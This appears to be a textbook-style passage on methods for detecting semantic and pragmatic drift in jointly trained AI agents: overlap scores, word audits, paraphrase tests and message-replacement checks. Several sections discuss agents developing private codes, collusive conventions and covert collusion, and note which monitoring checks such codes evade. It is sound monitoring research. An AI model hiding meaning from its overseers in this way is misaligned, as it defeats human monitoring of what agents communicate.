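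The other two scores measured word overlap with the human captions for the picture. One was the share of a message's words, excluding common ones such as "the", that appeared in the captions. The other was the share of its three-word sequences that appeared there. Both scores require human descriptions of the test items, and using them assumes that the descriptions mention everything true about each item.

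The researchers then tested whether each score predicted human success. For each speaker, they compared the scores of messages that led people to the right picture with the scores of those that did not. In the table, † marks a clear difference (*p* < 0.005). Messages with log probabilities closer to zero are more likely.

| Speaker | Log probability | Log probability given the picture | Shared words | Shared three-word sequences |
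|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning, likeliest word each time | −8.63 | −7.72 | 73% † | 30% † |
| Captioning, best of 20 samples | −8.71 | −7.77 | 81% | 37% |
| Fine-tuned, no penalty | −442.00 | −279.55 | 33% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned, with penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 70% † | 22% † |
| Multi-task, low captioning weight | −18.08 † | −19.67 | 78% † | 18% † |
| Multi-task, equal weights | −10.68 † | −10.64 | 63% † | 18% |
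| Simpler reranker | −10.18 † | −8.79 | 71% † | 24% † |
| Simpler reranker that also weighs caption probability | −8.95 | −7.94 | 78% † | 30% † |
| Noisy-channel reranker | −10.02 | −8.59 | 76% | 30% |

Shared words predicted human success for six of the nine speakers, shared three-word sequences for five, and ordinary log probability for three. The researchers had chosen log probability given the picture to detect semantic drift, but it did not predict human success for any speaker. None of the scores predicted human success for the noisy-channel reranker, the speaker that people understood best.

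The paper does not explain why the picture-based score did so badly. One possible reason is that a more specific caption is less probable but may help the listener more. For example, for one pair of pictures, a captioning speaker wrote "jenny is wearing a hat" and the noisy-channel reranker sent "jenny is wearing a funny hat".

The picture-based score is better for comparing whole speakers. People picked the right picture at least 77% of the time for the five speakers that scored above −9, and at most 71% of the time for the four that scored below −10. Ordinary log probability separates the same two groups, though, so using the picture added little. Word overlap ranks speakers poorly. The multi-task speaker with the low captioning weight shared more words with the human captions than the simpler reranker did (78% against 71%), but people understood it less often (71% against 81%). A tester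 could therefore use log probability to decide whether a training method has damaged an agent's language, and word overlap to find the messages most likely to confuse people.

Word overlap can be badly wrong about a single message. *IDRAAK* (2026), a method for checking translations of technical requirements, makes this criticism of BLEU, the overlap score from the translation game in the previous section. Suppose the correct message is "Your table for four is booked for seven on Friday". If the agent writes "five" instead of "four", nine of the ten words still match. "We have you down for Friday, four people, 7 pm" is correct, but only three of its ten words match.

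### Comparing messages with a known meaning

*IDRAAK* breaks each requirement into parts, such as numbers, conditions, times and the choice of "must" or "may", and compares the original with the translation part by part. A tester can do the same with a booking agent, because the booking record shows what the agent did. A reader who cannot see the record writes down the date, party size and seating given in the agent's messages, and a program compares these entries with the record. If the agent writes "I have put you by the window" but books the terrace, the seating entries will not match.

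This works for statements, but a question such as "The usual table?" can't be true or false. For questions, the tester can ask the reader which field the question is about, then check which field the agent fills in after the answer. "Our kitchen closes at ten" passes both checks because it is true and asks for nothing.

An easier method is to measure the distance between a message and a correct description automatically, but results from Wang, White and colleagues (2021) suggest that this is unreliable. In *Calibrate your listeners!*, they used a reference game with three pictures of coloured shapes, where a correct description might be "gray shape". They trained each speaker with a fixed listener that had learned from correct descriptions. One speaker could use only the 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the game's vocabulary, while another could use all 51,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

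In new games with the listener they had trained with, the small-vocabulary speaker scored 90% and the large-vocabulary speaker scored 94%. With a listener that had learned the game from different examples, they scored 80% and 36%, where guessing would give 33%. The large-vocabulary speaker had lost 95% of its success above chance (58 of 61 percentage points). It described one red shape with a string of words that included "suppressed", "Pagan" and "Mix".

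A simple count exposed the problem, because only 1% of that speaker's tokens came from the game's vocabulary. The researchers also used GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that often appear near it. They added the lists for each message and measured the distance from the sum to the correct description. The average distance was 13.0 for the failing speaker and 10.4 for one that had trained with 30 listeners and could communicate with new ones. Because the failing speaker often repeated words, which could inflate the sum, they also compared only the first word of each message. The distances were then 8.7 and 8.5, almost the same, although new listeners could understand only the second speaker.

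Changed meanings in fluent text are likely to be even harder to detect with this method. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers, so "inside" and "outside" can have numbers that are close together.

The speaker trained with 30 listeners described a gray shape as "gray gray gray". That is poor English, but new listeners understood it, so a fluency score can be low when the meaning is clear, as well as high when the meaning has changed.

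The listener in this experiment was frozen, which qualifies the first section's argument that a private meaning needs two partners that learn. A network can respond to nonsense in a definite way without having learned to, and this one did so with great confidence. The speaker only had to discover which nonsense led to which choice. An agent trained with a frozen simulator can therefore also pick up some partner-specific wording. If that agent is the control, the comparison shows only what the simulator's learning added.

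Wang and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of separately trained listeners gave much less confident answers to unfamiliar messages. A tester could send each of an agent's messages to several independent models and flag any that the models interpret differently. This would catch "suppressed suppressed Mix", but it would miss a changed meaning in "the tent is in the tree", because every model would agree on the ordinary meaning.

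### Auditing how the agents use single words

A word audit counts what accompanies a word when it is used. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) used one on a strategy game in which one network, the instructor, gives orders in English and another, the executor, controls an army. The instructor could choose only from the 500 instructions that people had used most often, so its grammar could not decay. Both networks first learned from 5,392 games between human teams and computer opponents, then trained together with a reward for winning.

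Joint training raised the agents' win rate from 30.3% to 65.7%. To find out whether the words had kept their meanings, Jacob and colleagues gave the executor a sample of instructions. They selected the cases where the instruction named a unit to build, such as an archer, and the executor built a unit. For each unit named, they calculated how often the executor built each type.

If the executor always built what the instruction named, the share of wrong units would be zero for every name. The shares added up to 2.98 across all the names, about as much as if three names had lost their meaning completely. For an executor trained with several instructors, each under different rules, the total was 1.98. The comparison does not include the executor from before joint training, so some of each total may be ordinary mistakes.

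The word "swordman" (the game's spelling) shifted in meaning more than most words did, towards "spearman". Spearmen are slightly stronger overall, so an executor that built them by mistake tended to win more often, and training reinforced the mistake. Because the rules of the game favour this shift, it may occur in every separate training run. A word audit would then catch a change that swapping partners between runs would miss.

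Jacob and colleagues also paired the executor with an instructor that had learned only from people. The win rate fell 17 points, from 65.7% to 48.4%. With three times as much joint training, the same change of instructor lowered it 28 points, from 86.9% to 59.2%. The human-taught instructor probably also chose weaker strategies, so these drops reflect differences in both tactics and language. The word audit avoids that problem because it measures only whether the executor built what the instruction named.

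The same paper works out when a meaning flips in the simplest possible game. The instructor sees which of two buttons is correct and sends "push red" or "push blue". Let *i* be the probability that it names the correct button, and *e* the probability that the executor pushes the button named. The pair's success rate is

*ie* + (1 − *i*)(1 − *e*),

because two mistakes cancel out. Jacob and colleagues count the meaning as drifted if *e* ends below ½, and they proved that this happens whenever *i* + *e* starts below 1. Suppose the executor starts out obeying 70% of the time but the instructor names the correct button only 20% of the time. Joint training will then bring the pair to perfect success with "push red" meaning "push blue". A partner that starts out with a good grasp of English can therefore lose it by training with a poor one.

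Language models can also shift what a phrase refers to. In one example from Sullivan and Koller's arithmetic experiments, a model that trained alone confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Checking what each phrase refers to could reveal such a shift.

For a booking agent, the tester can list every message that contains "window" and check what share of the resulting bookings were for a window table, before and after co-training. It also helps to start with the window-table bookings and count the words used to request them. This second kind of count revealed the use of "punk" for "child" in the translation game. Both counts need a few dozen uses of each word, and neither will find a meaning that depends on a whole phrase or on when in the conversation the word is used.

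*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) turns the audit into a regular procedure. It shows two agents the same events, checks whether they apply a term the same way, and certifies the term if their disagreement stays within a set limit. Later tests check whether certified terms have drifted. Restricting the agents to certified terms reduced disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. If one of the agents is co-trained, the other has to come from outside its training pair, because two networks that both used "punk" for "child" would agree perfectly and the term would be certified.

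### The paraphrase test

Unlike a word audit, a paraphrase test doesn't need a record of what each word should refer to. It needs only an independent writer, either a person or a language model, to reword each of the agent's messages without changing its meaning. The training partner receives the reworded message, but the agent still sees its original wording in the conversation history, so the only change is in what the partner reads. A partner that relies on the ordinary meaning should do about as well as before, while one that relies on private wording should do worse.

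For example, the writer might turn "The usual table?" into "Would you like the table you normally have?" The trained simulator has learned to treat the original as a question about the terrace but nothing about the new version, so it answers the new version "Yes" or "No" more or less at random.

Some loss is normal even without a private code, so the test needs a control pair, such as an agent and the frozen simulator it trained with. In this invented example, each result comes from 400 conversations.

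| Pair | Original messages | Paraphrased messages | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 92% | 74% | 18 |
| Control | 80% | 78% | 2 |

Paraphrasing lowers the co-trained pair's success by 16 points more than the control pair's, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The co-trained pair is 12 points ahead with the original messages but slightly behind with the paraphrases, so its advantage seems to have depended on the exact wording.

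#### What can go wrong

A paraphrase that leaves something out will lower any pair's score. The control pair accounts for this only if the writer makes similar mistakes with both sets of messages, but a co-trained agent's messages may be shorter and harder to paraphrase. The tester should have someone else check every paraphrase against the original.

A writer that sees the whole conversation may also infer that the agent is asking about seating and write "Would you like to sit on the terrace?" The simulator will then answer correctly, and the private meaning will go unnoticed. The same happens if the paraphrase keeps the crucial word, as in "Your usual table?" Nouns are a particular problem because most writers would keep "tree" when rewording "the tent is in the tree".

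The training partner may do worse on paraphrases because it is sensitive to style. A simulator trained over thousands of conversations with one terse agent might do badly with long, polite sentences even if it gives every word its ordinary meaning. To check, the tester can ask for paraphrases that match the originals in length and tone, and give both versions to a held-out simulator too. If the paraphrases lower the training partner's success but raise the held-out simulator's, the original wording probably had a meaning private to the agent and its training partner.

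#### Results with jointly trained language models

The best recent results come from two language models trained together for a different purpose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a language model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, in English, and a second model to reconstruct the numbers from the description. The reward depended on how accurate the reconstruction was, with a penalty for moving too far from the initial model. It did not require the description to make sense to a person.

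These are good conditions for a private code, but the researchers found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly, and the loss did not grow during training. Accuracy fell a lot when rewriting removed contradictory claims or cut the description to two or three sentences, because both changes took out information that the second model could use. Anyone who mistook these rewrites for faithful paraphrases would have reported a private code.

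Both models had first learned from ordinary written summaries. In some early runs without this preparation, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions became more accurate.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, repeated the paraphrase test on a released pair of this kind. The scale runs from 0 for the original description to 1 for a description of a different conversation. Paraphrases scored 0.021. The model that wrote them came from the same family as the pair, so the paraphrases may have kept some patterns that an unrelated model would have removed.

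Another test in the same paper shows why a small loss can be hard to interpret. Denamganaï changed one claim in each description to make it false, then used the second model to score the true and false versions against the original numbers. The true version scored higher in only 60.2% of 35 cases, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so the result could be chance. Neither a change of wording nor a small change of meaning had much effect on the second model. A paraphrase test should therefore include some edits that change the meaning. If these don't lower the partner's success, its success with paraphrases is no evidence that it reads the messages as English.

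Edits that change meaning are hard to produce reliably. When the rewriting model was told to change one claim, a separate check confirmed that the meaning had changed in only 48% of cases.

A paraphrase test could show whether the "collusive conventions" of the telesales pair with a shared reward in *IB-RL* lay in its wording, but it would miss a code based on the choice of what to mention. If "Our kitchen closes at ten" is reworded as "We stop serving food at 10 pm", the simulator may still take it as a hint to ask for another day. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) likewise found that rewording affected a partner that shared a wording-based code but not an outsider, and proved that comparing their responses misses codes carried by meaning.

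### Checking that the partner uses the message

An audit might show that the agent writes "Our kitchen closes at ten" whenever the terrace is full. The sentence may be a code for a full terrace, or the simulator may be ignoring it. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found messages that carried information their recipient did not use.

Their agents played short games in which each could send a symbol before both chose an action. The payoffs changed every round, and both agents could see them. The researchers measured how closely an agent's symbol *m* was related to its own next action *a* with a standard formula, mutual information:

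sum over all *a* and *m* of P(*a*, *m*) × ln[P(*a*, *m*) ÷ (P(*a*)P(*m*))].

The score is zero if the symbol gives no information about the action. In games with two actions, it was 0.202, and one agent's symbols clearly indicated its next action. Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents, replacing every symbol with a random one before the other agent saw it. The score was still 0.198, although the other agent could not have been using the original symbols.

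The relationship was a side effect of the network's design. The same layers produced the action and the symbol, so the symbol reflected the coming action. When separate networks produced them, the figure fell to 0.028. Most current language models also produce their messages and actions with the same network, so a regular pattern in an agent's messages does not prove that the messages serve a purpose.

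To test whether a message matters, the tester has to change it and see what the recipient does. Lowe and colleagues tried each possible symbol, kept everything else the same, and recalculated the probabilities of the other agent's actions. In 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games, changing the symbol had almost no effect on those probabilities.

Deleting the message can be misleading, because a network may behave strangely when it receives an empty input it has never seen, even if the messages contained nothing useful. It is better to replace the message with one the agent could plausibly have written at that point.

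This method can also detect pragmatic drift that a paraphrase test misses. The tester replaces "Our kitchen closes at ten" with another true remark that is no more relevant, such as "We have parking at the back", and gives both versions to the trained simulator and to a newcomer. Suppose the simulator asks for another day 85% of the time after the kitchen remark and 10% of the time after the parking remark, while human newcomers who read the same conversations do so 12% and 10% of the time. Changing the remark shifts the simulator's rate by 75 percentage points and the human rate by only 2, so the kitchen sentence has almost certainly acquired a private meaning. The tester has to suspect a sentence before testing it, and the best candidates are messages after which outside readers fail to predict the partner's reply.

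The table shows which kinds of drift each measure can detect.

| Measure | What it needs | Structural drift | Semantic drift | Pragmatic drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity or fluency ratings | A reference language model or raters | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Likelihood given the picture or record | A model trained on human descriptions | Yes | Sometimes, in averages over many messages | No |
| Word overlap | Human descriptions of the same items | Partly | Sometimes, but it penalises correct paraphrases | No |
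| Comparison with a known meaning | A record of what the agent did | No | Yes, for statements | No |
| Word audit | The same record and dozens of uses of each word | No | Yes, for single words | No |
| Paraphrase test | An independent writer and a control pair | Partly, if the writer can restate broken English | Yes, if the paraphrase replaces the affected words | Only if the private meaning depends on exact wording |
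| Replacing a message with another true one | Conversations that can be replayed, and a newcomer for comparison | No | Partly | Yes, for messages already under suspicion |
| Gap between the training partner and people | Human participants | Yes | Yes | Yes, but without showing which messages are responsible |
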